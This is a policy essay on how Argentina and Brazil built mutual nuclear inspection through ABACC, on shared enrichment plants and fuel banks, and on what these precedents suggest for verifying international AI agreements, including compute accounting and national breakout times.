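Argentina suggested mutual inspections in 1985, but Brazil held back because it had not yet disclosed the navy's programme. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed deep shafts at Cachimbo, an air force range, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* describes the dam, Argentina's enrichment announcement and the shafts as three consecutive crises, and says Sarney and Alfonsín took "a leap of faith" in deciding to trust each other.

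Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Alfonsín went to the navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney saw the Ezeiza reprocessing plant that November. The presidents took no measurements, and either government could have hidden a great deal. But each host had to order its nuclear establishment to admit the neighbour's officials and scientists, which was useful practice for inspections.

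New presidents built on the visits with formal agreements. Fernando Collor of Brazil publicly closed the Cachimbo shaft in September 1990. Two months later, he and Carlos Menem of Argentina declared a common nuclear policy, with a shared system for accounting for nuclear material. A treaty of July 1991 made the system binding and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The treaty also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions. *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry* (Stuenkel, 2015) describes this ban as an outcome of the secret talks and trust-building of the 1980s.

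That December, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so they were inspecting each other for years before either joined the treaty.

### How an inspection works

Each plant's operator records the nuclear material it receives, ships and holds. National regulators send these records to ABACC, which keeps accounts for both countries under common rules and passes reports to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts against the material itself. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation to verify enrichment, take samples for laboratory analysis, and examine seals and camera recordings.

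Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's country. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that they work in their own country's nuclear industry and join particular missions when ABACC calls them, which gives the agency people who know how such plants run. They are not permanent ABACC staff.

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under inspection | 50 | 25 |
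| Enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections (included above) | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors called up | 27 Brazilians | 28 Argentines |

In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 98 inspectors on its list. Argentine inspectors who were called up spent an average of about two weeks in Brazil that year, while their Brazilian counterparts spent less than a week in Argentina. Inspections in Brazil took more effort partly because inspectors had to watch used fuel being moved into dry storage at the Angra 2 power station between April and September.

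IAEA inspectors work alongside ABACC's, sharing equipment and auditing records with them, but each agency draws its own conclusions. This duplication guards against collusion. If Brazil and Argentina both wanted a bomb, they might excuse each other's violations, and the IAEA would have no reason to go along with them.

The treaty gives the two countries equal rights even though their enrichment capacities differ. Each appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission and six of the twelve officers in its secretariat, and the top post alternates between them every year. If Brazil doubles its enrichment capacity, Argentina gets no right to match it or to demand a cut, but Argentine inspectors track the extra uranium.

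### The screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was finishing a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. IAEA inspectors arrived that spring and found that Brazil had hidden parts of the site and its equipment. Brazilian officials said their centrifuges were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if outsiders saw the machines. They offered to let inspectors test the area around the plant and the uranium entering and leaving it, according to the Arms Control Association.

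People were quick to suspect Brazil that year because inspectors were also struggling to get information from Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding a centrifuge design secretly obtained from Germany or Pakistan. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), a *Science* article by Gary Milhollin and Liz Palmer, warns that the plant could fuel several bombs a year and that any deal on access would set a precedent for Iran.

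Brazil's offer relied on the fact that a centrifuge can separate uranium but can't create or destroy it. Inspectors calculate any missing material as:

Missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 71 kg of uranium-235. If it makes reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent and leaves waste at 0.3 percent, inspectors should find about 1,110 kg of product and 8,890 kg of waste, which together contain the same 71 kg. If the operator had secretly taken enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, 25 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, more than a third of the total, and inspectors could detect the loss without seeing the centrifuge rotors.

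The calculation fails if the operator feeds in undeclared uranium, because the declared amounts would still balance and the extra product could leave unnoticed. Inspectors also have to look for unexpected pipes that could carry uranium in or out, and check that nobody has reconnected the centrifuges to enrich uranium further. Swabs can also help by picking up particles of highly enriched uranium, which would show that the plant had made some.

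Under a compromise, Brazil readmitted IAEA inspectors on 19 October 2004, and they reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not the other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). A technical team returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, and the IAEA then accepted an inspection plan. Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* dates the plant's opening to May 2006.

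Brazil was right that inspectors could check for diversion without seeing its rotors. But the compromise did not answer the critics' separate point that measuring uranium cannot reveal who designed a centrifuge. If Brazil had bought the design on the black market, the screens would have helped to hide it. The screens also made it harder to estimate how much uranium the plant could enrich if Brazil broke out, which depends on the performance of each machine. Argentina showed little alarm, perhaps because its inspectors had already worked around screened centrifuges at Aramar.

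### Did inspection create the trust?

Democratisation explains only part of how ABACC came about. Elected presidents did the most to open the plants, but cooperation began under the two countries' military regimes, when generals signed the 1980 agreement and sent the first advance notice in 1983. Pereira (2017) finds that military officials dominated the dialogue from 1979 to 1982, and that civilians took a growing part from 1983 and built the institutions between 1988 and 1991.

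Another explanation is that there was little hostility to overcome. Brazil and Argentina had not fought each other since 1852, and after the dam settlement they had no serious territorial dispute. Both resented the NPT and American limits on nuclear exports, which gave their nuclear officials a common complaint. In 2012 researchers questioned former officials from both countries together, and Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the discussion in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes from this research that a political rivalry existed but never became a nuclear one.

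That conclusion partly conflicts with the Wilson Center's account of the same project, in which the presidents averted a competitive spiral, because they had less to avert if there was no nuclear rivalry. The two accounts can both be true if neither government had decided to build a bomb but each had enough secret plants to frighten the other later. The Cachimbo shafts could easily have frightened a more suspicious Argentine president.

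The order of events suggests that formal inspection mostly followed trust. By the time ABACC's inspectors started work in 1992, the presidents had toured the most sensitive plants and Collor had closed the shaft. The presidents' visits probably helped to create that trust, though, since they gave Argentina its first look inside a programme that Brazil had hidden for years.

Inspection has more clearly helped maintain trust when politicians fall out. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has called Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, corrupt, and the two have been openly hostile. ABACC, which sends Argentine engineers to check seals at Brazil's Angra nuclear plant, still completed all its planned inspections for 2024.

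### The protocol and the submarine

Both countries have long declined to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access to undeclared sites. In May 2026 Brazil told the NPT review conference that such protocols are voluntary and that efforts to strengthen safeguards should take account of arrangements like ABACC (Brazil 2026). Brazilian officials have also said the country will not take on more commitments while the nuclear powers fail to disarm, according to CSIS's *Brazil Moves Closer to Developing a Nuclear-Powered Submarine*.

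The complaint about disarmament is fair, but it doesn't reassure anyone about Brazil. ABACC substitutes well for the Additional Protocol at declared plants but less well elsewhere, because its inspectors spend their time at the 75 facilities on its list. Brazil's secret programme of the 1980s was the kind of activity the protocol is meant to find.

In 2025, Brazil's minister of mines and energy, Alexandre Silveira, made the refusal look worse by not ruling out nuclear weapons as part of a future defence strategy. His ministry later said its nuclear work remained civilian, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. Brazil's constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes.

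The submarine is a harder problem because the NPT does not ban nuclear engines, and inspectors cannot board a submarine at sea to check its fuel. Article 13 of the four-party agreement provides for "special procedures" while a state uses nuclear material for propulsion, but leaves the parties to work them out. Brazil sent a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that the IAEA replied with its own measures, tailored to protect secret information about the fuel and the reactor. In September 2024 the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil tested a way of checking the design of a prototype reactor on land without exposing those secrets.

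A final arrangement might resemble the one at Resende, with inspectors measuring the fuel before it enters the closed part of the programme and again when it comes out. But inspectors can return to Resende at short notice, while fuel may stay inside a submarine for years. If some went missing soon after loading, they might not find out until the next refuelling.

*Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) argues that Brazil, Australia and South Korea, which all want nuclear-powered submarines, will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. Brazil says its submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will use low-enriched uranium. That claim is too strong, since enriching uranium even to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

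Australia will receive highly enriched uranium instead, but in welded units that need no refuelling. In *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, Kwong and Dalton (2026) explain that Brazil's reactors will need refuelling several times and that its navy runs the enrichment programme. Australia's fuel is therefore closer to weapons material but harder to get at. Rauf's worry is most persuasive when applied to imitators, because a government with worse intentions than Brazil's could use a submarine programme as an excuse to keep inspectors away from enriched uranium.

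Japan noted in 2025 that the technical talks had accelerated (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*), and Brazil still described them as under way in May 2026. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due 13 years late, in 2038, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The delay gives the negotiators time, although the prototype on land will need an arrangement sooner.

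### Borrowing inspectors from a rival

ABACC has had little influence on plans for AI. No prominent proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to use it as the main model, although MIRI's draft would also put inspectors from rival countries on site. The 2023 paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites the four-party agreement.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. But for a multilateral AI treaty, they recommend a new organisation with its own inspectors, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

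They also see a staffing problem, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. ABACC's part-time system would help, since an AI company could lend an engineer for two weeks a year without losing them. But that engineer would then return to a competitor of the company they had inspected. An Argentine inspector who learned how Brazil's centrifuges worked could not have built a rival plant in a month, but an AI inspector might be able to take away a good training method in a notebook. AI inspectors borrowed from industry would therefore need screens that hide more than the ones around the centrifuges at Resende, or a long wait before returning to related work.

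### Measuring computation without seeing the model

Inspectors could treat a data centre somewhat like Resende. They would leave the models and code hidden, and measure the electricity used, the number of chips and the hours each chip ran. They would also check the network cables, as they check the pipes at Resende. Large training runs need fast connections among many chips, so rewiring could reveal that the data centre was being used for a different purpose.

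A balance of this kind would need to be very precise. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounted for 99 percent of them, the remaining 1 percent would be enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at full capacity, more than two and a half times the training limit in MIRI's draft. The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1 percent at a large reprocessing plant.

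Computation is also harder to account for after the fact. An inspector who arrives late at an enrichment plant can still weigh the uranium, but computation leaves no material to weigh, so the meters would have to run continuously and resist tampering. Even perfect totals would show only how much computation the chips had done. The same number of chip-hours could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would also need to check the type of work, which the uranium balance never required.

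### Visits before treaties

The visits of 1987 and 1988 may be the easiest part to copy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts, separate from any bargaining, and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves trial inspections of data centres until its fifth phase, partly because the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on a model inspection agreement.

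Argentina and Brazil show that countries can begin a few voluntary visits without waiting for an international system. The United States and China could each let a team from the other tour one data centre, with meters attached to equipment that neither side considers secret. The tours would prove little about compliance, but they would show which measurements each government could tolerate.

The United States and China would first have to decide whom to send. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a national nuclear energy commission whose staff could talk to each other. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the United States nor China has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced AI. Brazil's civilian commission did not control the navy's nuclear programme either, so the lack of a single responsible institution is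 a reason to start with modest visits rather than do nothing.

The South American pace would be far too slow for AI. Nearly seven years passed between Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu and the start of the four-party agreement. If the computation needed to train a given system fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of more than 1,000 in that time.

### How the United States and China differ

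Brazil and Argentina could be open with each other because neither expected a small nuclear lead to settle anything important. According to an article in War on the Rocks, reciprocal AI monitoring depends on the same condition. If a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage, the country behind would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but the leader would have little reason to provide it.

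Countries can agree to inspect each other even when their rivalry is severe. The United States and the Soviet Union had far more to fear from each other than Argentina and Brazil did. Yet, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. But a trained AI model, which can be sent out over a cable, would be harder to track than the large missiles the Americans were looking for at Votkinsk, which had to leave by truck.

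The number of sites would be manageable. ABACC covers 75 facilities, and the world has perhaps a few hundred to just over a thousand data centres above 10 MW, many of them outside the United States and China. Data centres differ more from nuclear facilities in how much attention each one needs. ABACC used 543 inspector-days in 2024, or about one and a half inspectors at work on an average day. That is enough to monitor uranium under seal, but a large data centre could break MIRI's training limit in a few hours.

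Argentina and Brazil also had the IAEA, which was already 34 years old when they created ABACC. It supplied tested methods, and it could take a violation to the UN Security Council if ABACC's four commissioners split evenly. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about a meter reading, they would have no comparable agency to turn to, and either government could veto any action by the Council.

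## Shared enrichment plants and fuel banks, and their AI equivalents

Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's enrichment plants, but both still have them. Diplomats have also tried to make national plants unnecessary, either by having countries share ownership of a few large plants or by guaranteeing fuel to countries without their own. A country that can rely on buying reactor fuel has less reason to build centrifuges, and a country without centrifuges or a reprocessing plant is usually years from a bomb.

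How well a fuel bank or shared plant works depends on why a country wants its own plant. An expert group's report for the IAEA (2005) lists several motives besides weapons: to depend less on foreigners, to avoid repeating bad experiences with suppliers, to gain national prestige, and to make fuel more cheaply than existing plants do. A supply guarantee helps with dependence and distrust. A country seeking prestige needs some other inducement, such as a trade deal, and a government set on getting a bomb may turn down even a very profitable share in someone else's plant.

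### The plan of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) went further than any later scheme. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the plants, the stocks of fissile material and the uranium that fed the plants. The Authority's charter would spread the plants evenly among countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert the others without getting far ahead of them.

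The plan would have done more to warn of a country's move toward a bomb than to prevent it. With plants spread around the world, many countries would have been closer to a bomb than they were in 1946. Their safety would have depended on no country gaining much by moving first, the condition Schelling later set for a disarmed world.

The plan's main difficulty was the transition. Only the United States had bombs, and the committee expected its position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The authority would first take control of uranium supplies everywhere, while American plants and bombs would pass to it, or cease to exist, on a schedule still to be negotiated. The committee pointed out that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would have the advantage because the plants would still be on its territory, which Soviet leaders could also foresee.

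The committee had foreseen that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later.

### Four later designs

Later schemes left most plants in national hands. Four of them show the main choices.

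| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, a third each | French majority, with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Iranian partners | Russian majority, with Kazakh, Ukrainian and Armenian stakes | The IAEA |
| Who runs it | Urenco | France | Russia | A Kazakh company stores the uranium |
| Who holds the technology | The founding countries | France | Russia | Nobody, since the bank enriches nothing |
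| In a crisis | Each host could seize the plants on its soil | France controls the plant and the fuel | Russia controls the plant and the site of its reserve | The IAEA decides who may buy, but Kazakhstan controls the site |

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created Urenco in 1971 and shared centrifuge technology. The three governments now supervise the company under the Treaty of Almelo, separately from its shareholders, according to Urenco. That separation mattered in 2013, when the Dutch government agreed to sell its one-third stake if it could ensure non-proliferation, safety and supply. Any buyer would have had to work within the treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The Dutch government still holds the stake.

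Sharing the technology also gave more people the chance to steal it, and one theft did more to spread enrichment than any fuel guarantee has done to prevent it. In the early 1970s, Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and later supplied them to Iran and Libya. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on one of those designs.

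Urenco has since built a plant in the United States on what the industry calls "black-box" terms, meaning that the host gets the enriched uranium but no access to the centrifuges. A customer can therefore run a plant without learning how to build the machines. The French company Areva also wanted centrifuges to replace its old plant. A treaty text published by the UK government describes the joint venture that Areva and Urenco set up to develop and make them.

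The black box has worked well so far, but mostly in countries such as the United States and France, which already had nuclear weapons and had no reason to seize a foreign centrifuge. Scholars count Germany and the Netherlands as latent nuclear states partly because of Urenco's plants there. The consortium therefore spread latent capacity among its founders while reducing other countries' need for their own enrichment plants.

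### What Eurodif taught Iran

Eurodif kept its technology in France, and nobody is known to have built a bomb with its help, but it had trouble with a customer, Iran. Iran bought Sweden's 10 percent share in 1974, according to *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025). Iran lent the company $1 billion, and later another $180 million, in return for a contract for enriched uranium.

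Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif. After the 1979 revolution, its new government halted most of the shah's nuclear programme, then fell out with France over the loan and the fuel. The dispute went through the courts for years. France agreed to repay the loan in November 1986, a week after gunmen killed Georges Besse, Eurodif's longtime director. According to Nephew and Clawson, the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest. France did not pay until 1991.

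Iranian officials still say that France withheld the uranium under American pressure and that Iran can never again rely only on foreigners. The grievance is real, since Iran paid for fuel it didn't get and, as a partner with neither the plant nor the technology, could do little about it. But it is a weaker justification for what Iran built later, because Russia has contracts to fuel the reactors at Bushehr, and Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium was no use in those reactors. Nephew and Clawson think Iran also hoped to keep a weapons option.

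### Two reserves of fuel

Governments spent years discussing guarantees of nuclear fuel that would not depend on one supplier. An international committee on the subject stopped meeting in the 1980s without agreeing even on principles. Interest revived after 2005 and led to two reserves of uranium.

Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006. Russia and Kazakhstan set up the pilot centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, the next year (Loukianova, *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*). Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Members get access to enrichment but not to the technology, and they remain free to build their own plants, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. Ukraine took a 10 percent stake and could expect cheaper fuel. After Russia invaded, that stake was probably worth little to Ukraine as insurance for its fuel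 supply.

Angarsk also has a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which has been available to IAEA members since February 2011. A country qualifies if it is in good standing with the agency and cannot buy fuel elsewhere for political reasons. Russia paid for the stock. Buyers pay a price based on the spot market, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*.

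The other reserve belongs to the IAEA and sits in a metallurgical plant at Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave the first $50 million. Total contributions reached $150 million, enough to run the reserve for an estimated 20 years, according to NucNet. The IAEA received the last of 60 cylinders in December 2019, which brought the stock to 90 tonnes.

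That is one full load for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three of the partial reloads that reactors normally take (IAEA). It would provide about one reload for each of the two larger reactors that Saudi Arabia plans. South Korea, with about 26 reactors, would use it up very quickly. The bank therefore suits newcomers better than large users, which have the strongest economic case for their own enrichment plants.

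Buyers must have a full safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem in their country. They must also have failed to get fuel by any other means. These conditions are sensible, but they make the guarantee weakest for a country in dispute with the board, such as Iran, which could not use the bank today.

The expert group had warned about a bank that existed only as promises from suppliers, because the uranium would stay in the countries its customers trusted least. Kazakhstan was a better choice because it gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union and has no enrichment plant that could turn the stock into bomb material. The lack of a plant matters because the stock's 90 tonnes, enriched to just under 5 percent, could yield enough material for more than 100 bombs if enriched further. In June 2026 Kazakhstan also came up as a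 possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*.

The chemical form is also a compromise. Both banks hold uranium hexafluoride, which can be stored for years and is easy to transport, but is also the form that centrifuges enrich. Finished fuel would be safer, but manufacturers tailor it to each reactor, so no bank could stock enough varieties.

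### Whether supply has kept newcomers out

No government appears to have drawn on either reserve. They may still have been useful, because a reserve can discourage suppliers from cutting countries off even if it never sells any fuel. But it is hard to name a country that gave up enrichment because of one. The nearest case is the United Arab Emirates, which promised in 2009 to forgo enrichment, but it did so to get American nuclear cooperation, before either reserve existed. According to an NTI account of the Angarsk reserve, some governments also objected on principle to restricting technology because others called it "sensitive".

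The ordinary fuel market is a more likely reason that most countries with reactors have never built an enrichment plant. In 2005 the expert group found several competing suppliers and more enrichment capacity than customers needed. The American Interest's *Containing the Nuclear Red Zone Threat* (2006) calculated that a national plant made economic sense only for a country with at least ten large reactors, and fuel is a small part of what a reactor costs to run.

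Expense and export controls may explain much of why so few countries enrich uranium, but supply contracts probably kept countries that wanted only electricity from building their own plants. Pakistan and North Korea wanted bombs, and cheap fuel would not have changed that. Japan bought most of its fuel abroad but still built a national fuel cycle.

The market may also be less reassuring now that American law is about to shut out Russian uranium.

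### The consortium offered to Iran in 2025

On 31 May 2025 American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional enrichment consortium to Iran. The idea was attractive because each side could call it a success. Iran would take part in enrichment, and the United States could say that Iran no longer had a national programme.

The difficulty was where to put the centrifuges. If Iran only bought a share in a plant abroad, it would be in the same position as it had been with Eurodif. Iran could have turned ore into gas and sent it elsewhere for enrichment, but it resisted a reduced role. A black-box plant inside Iran would have kept centrifuges on Iranian soil, which was what worried Washington.

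Nephew and Clawson were especially sceptical of the last arrangement. They argued that foreign staff could not stop Iran from taking over the plant and might become hostages. Negotiators should therefore, they concluded, count every centrifuge on Iranian soil as one that Iran could use in a breakout, whoever owned or ran it. They also saw no shortage of reactor fuel in the region that would justify a new plant.

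They are right about breakout, though a seizure would at least be obvious. They give less weight to another possible benefit, which is that foreign engineers working in a plant every day might notice diversion sooner than visiting inspectors. The IAEA's expert group also thought a mixed staff would make diversion less likely. But a declared plant can help hide a secret one by providing an innocent explanation for purchases, specialists and traces of uranium.

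Iran asked for clarification. Israel attacked on 13 June, before the next round of talks, and the proposal has not led to a consortium.

### American terms for Saudi Arabia

The United States has meanwhile offered Saudi Arabia a route to enriching uranium on its own soil. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. Donald Trump denied reports that it allowed enrichment (Dalton, 2026, *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*), but the text sent to Congress on 24 August sets out how the parties could approve enrichment.

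According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the United States and Saudi Arabia would spend two years studying whether enriching uranium in the kingdom was worthwhile. If both then agreed in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent. After another study, the limit could rise to 20 percent. Enriching to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

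Other terms are known only from press reports and may be in two confidential letters. The United States would reportedly build the plant as a black box. If the study opposed the plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. In that case the agreement would only postpone a national plant.

Saudi Arabia would not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, IAEA inspectors could visit sites involved in the American cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. This would give them good access to declared plants but apparently no right to visit undeclared ones. The omission is serious because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

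The size of a commercial plant is a further problem. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses more than 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, so a plant supplying the two planned Saudi reactors, of 1,400 megawatts each, would need a capacity of roughly 300,000 SWU a year. That is about sixty times the capacity the 2015 deal left Iran, assuming each Iranian centrifuge did 1 SWU a year. At that rate, the plant could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in six days. Having to rearrange unfamiliar machines would add time, perhaps a lot, but no plausible commercial plant could meet a one-year standard if its host seized it and could run it.

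Preventing proliferation therefore depends almost entirely on the black box. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak during the joint study or through information that Saudi regulators need, and that the kingdom might nationalise the plant if relations broke down. Supporters of the agreement reply that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer safeguards. Neither has done so, and non-binding export guidelines that both should follow call for the Additional Protocol or a similar regional arrangement before such a transfer.

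AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the 30-year agreement to enter into force in December, although the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress could still make it hard to carry out.

### Shared computing centres

An AI agreement would need to offer something to countries other than the two leaders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They suggest attracting other countries with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such access would provide computing power much as the fuel bargain provides uranium.

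One AI equivalent of a shared enrichment plant would pool chips. Some proposals would also pool research, so that a single international project builds the most advanced AI. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggested modelling such a project on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites and in which the United States at first held a majority. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever owns it. A shared centre that ran only permitted models would avoid that objection.

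The effect of shared computing centres on AI breakout times would depend on where the chips were. Suppose two countries have 60,000 H100s each, and each keeps 10,000 and contributes 50,000 to shared centres. The table shows how long a government would take to perform the illustrative 10²⁷ operations at full capacity if it seized all the chips on its soil.

| Location of the 100,000 shared chips | Each founding country | Each host country |
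|---|---|---|
| Half in each founding country | 6 months | The founders are the hosts |
| All in one other country | 3 years | 4 months |
| Spread equally over five other countries | 3 years | 19 months |

Splitting the chips between the founders resembles the 1946 plan, but it wouldn't lengthen anyone's breakout time, because each founder could still recover all 60,000 of its chips. The split would make a breakout more obvious, and the other founder could respond at the same speed, but that helps only if a short head start isn't decisive.

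Putting everything in one outside country lengthens the founders' breakout times but gives the host a very short one. Spreading the chips over five hosts is safer, provided the hosts don't act together. A small host might also lack the researchers to use what it seized, though it could hire them or ally with a government that had plenty.

The founders could fit the chips with locks that open only with both countries' consent. But a government that seized a centre would have months to break the locks, and chips take less specialised knowledge to run than unfamiliar centrifuges.

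### Access to models in place of training

Guaranteed access to models would lengthen the breakout time of the countries that accepted it. A country that rented its AI and kept only 1,000 H100s would need decades to reach the same 10²⁷ operations, while one that bought 100,000 to train its own models would need months. The supplier's breakout time would not change, so the inequality between them would grow. The guarantee would have to require recipients to promise not to build large training centres. Angarsk's members made no such promise about enrichment, so they could use the shared plant and still enrich uranium themselves.

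Access to a model is in most respects a worse substitute for training one than reactor fuel is for enriching uranium. A reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel inside it, and its owner can store the next load, whereas a supplier can end remote access to a model in seconds. Buyers can test fuel on delivery, but they might not be able to tell whether a supplier has weakened a model or is reading what they send it. A model good enough at AI research would also help a country develop the system it had promised not to train, while reactor fuel can't help its owner build centrifuges.

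Countries would also have reason to doubt the promise. Iran still cites its experience with Eurodif, which began half a century ago, as a reason to distrust foreign suppliers. Washington had never guaranteed Chinese companies access to chips abroad, but its November 2026 rule on their use of those chips showed how quickly access can be lost.

An AI equivalent of the Kazakh fuel bank might help. A neutral body could hold copies of permitted models and enough chips to run them, and step in if a supplier cut off a country that had kept its promises. The copies would soon be out of date at the current pace of progress, but would keep their value, much as uranium does, under an agreement that froze AI capabilities. The guarantee would therefore be most credible if such an agreement were already in place.

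The bank would also have to be secure against theft. Khan needed years and an industrial programme to turn stolen drawings into enriched uranium. Someone who stole a model could run it the same day on ordinary data-centre chips and continue training it. Giving each country its own copy would protect it from being cut off, but would also permanently give it the same head start a thief would get.

### Chips on somebody else's soil

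The closest existing AI equivalent to a black-box enrichment plant may be the 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help run it. Its purpose is commercial and strategic, and the Emirates has not promised to stop training its own models.

If 100 megawatts can power 100,000 H100s, the chips powered by the first planned 200 megawatts could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months, and the full campus could do so in a little over two days. Hosting the campus therefore greatly shortens the Emirates' potential breakout time, even if the American operators control every chip. It lengthens breakout time for foreign customers that rely on the campus and have few chips at home, because the host or the operators could deny them access.

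Washington would still have some leverage over a host that seized the chips, because it could stop sending replacements, software updates and engineers. That leverage would matter over several years, as machines failed, but hardly at all during a two-month training run.

Legal protection would do little to prevent a host government from seizing a shared facility. The IAEA's expert group considered giving shared nuclear plants "extra-territorial" status, which limits the host's jurisdiction over the site. A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would do something similar for "data embassies", applying foreign law to data held in the kingdom. Such status could stop a local court from ordering a handover, but it would not stop soldiers from taking the site by force. An estimate of the host's AI breakout time should therefore count all the chips on its territory, as Nephew and Clawson would count all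 the centrifuges in Iran.

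## What unequal breakout times would demand of an AI agreement

Suppose two countries agree not to build a certain kind of AI, and one could break out of the agreement much faster than the other. Four lengths of time determine how safe the slower country is: the faster country's AI breakout time (F), the slower country's AI breakout time (S), the time it takes to detect a violation (D), and the time it takes to respond (R).

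A party that discovers a violation can try to stop it, for instance with sanctions, a cut-off of chip supplies or even sabotage. It can also resume its own work and try to match the violator. The one-year standard for Iran was meant to leave time to stop a violation. In Schelling's account of disarmament, countries would deter each other by being able to rearm, so they would rely on matching.

### Stopping a violation or matching it

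To stop the faster party, the slower one has to act before the breakout is complete:

D + R < F

To match it, the slower party starts its own breakout after D months and finishes after D + S. The violator finishes after F, so it leads by:

Lead = D + S − F

Matching works only if this is shorter than a decisive lead, which would let the violator impose its will on the other party or keep it from ever catching up.

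In a hypothetical example, the faster party needs 6 months to break out (F) and the slower party needs 18 (S), while detection takes 2 months (D) and response takes 6 (R). If the faster party violates the agreement, detection and response take 8 months in total, so the slower party is 2 months too late to stop it. If the slower party tries to match the violator by starting its own breakout upon detection, it finishes in month 20, 14 months after the violator.

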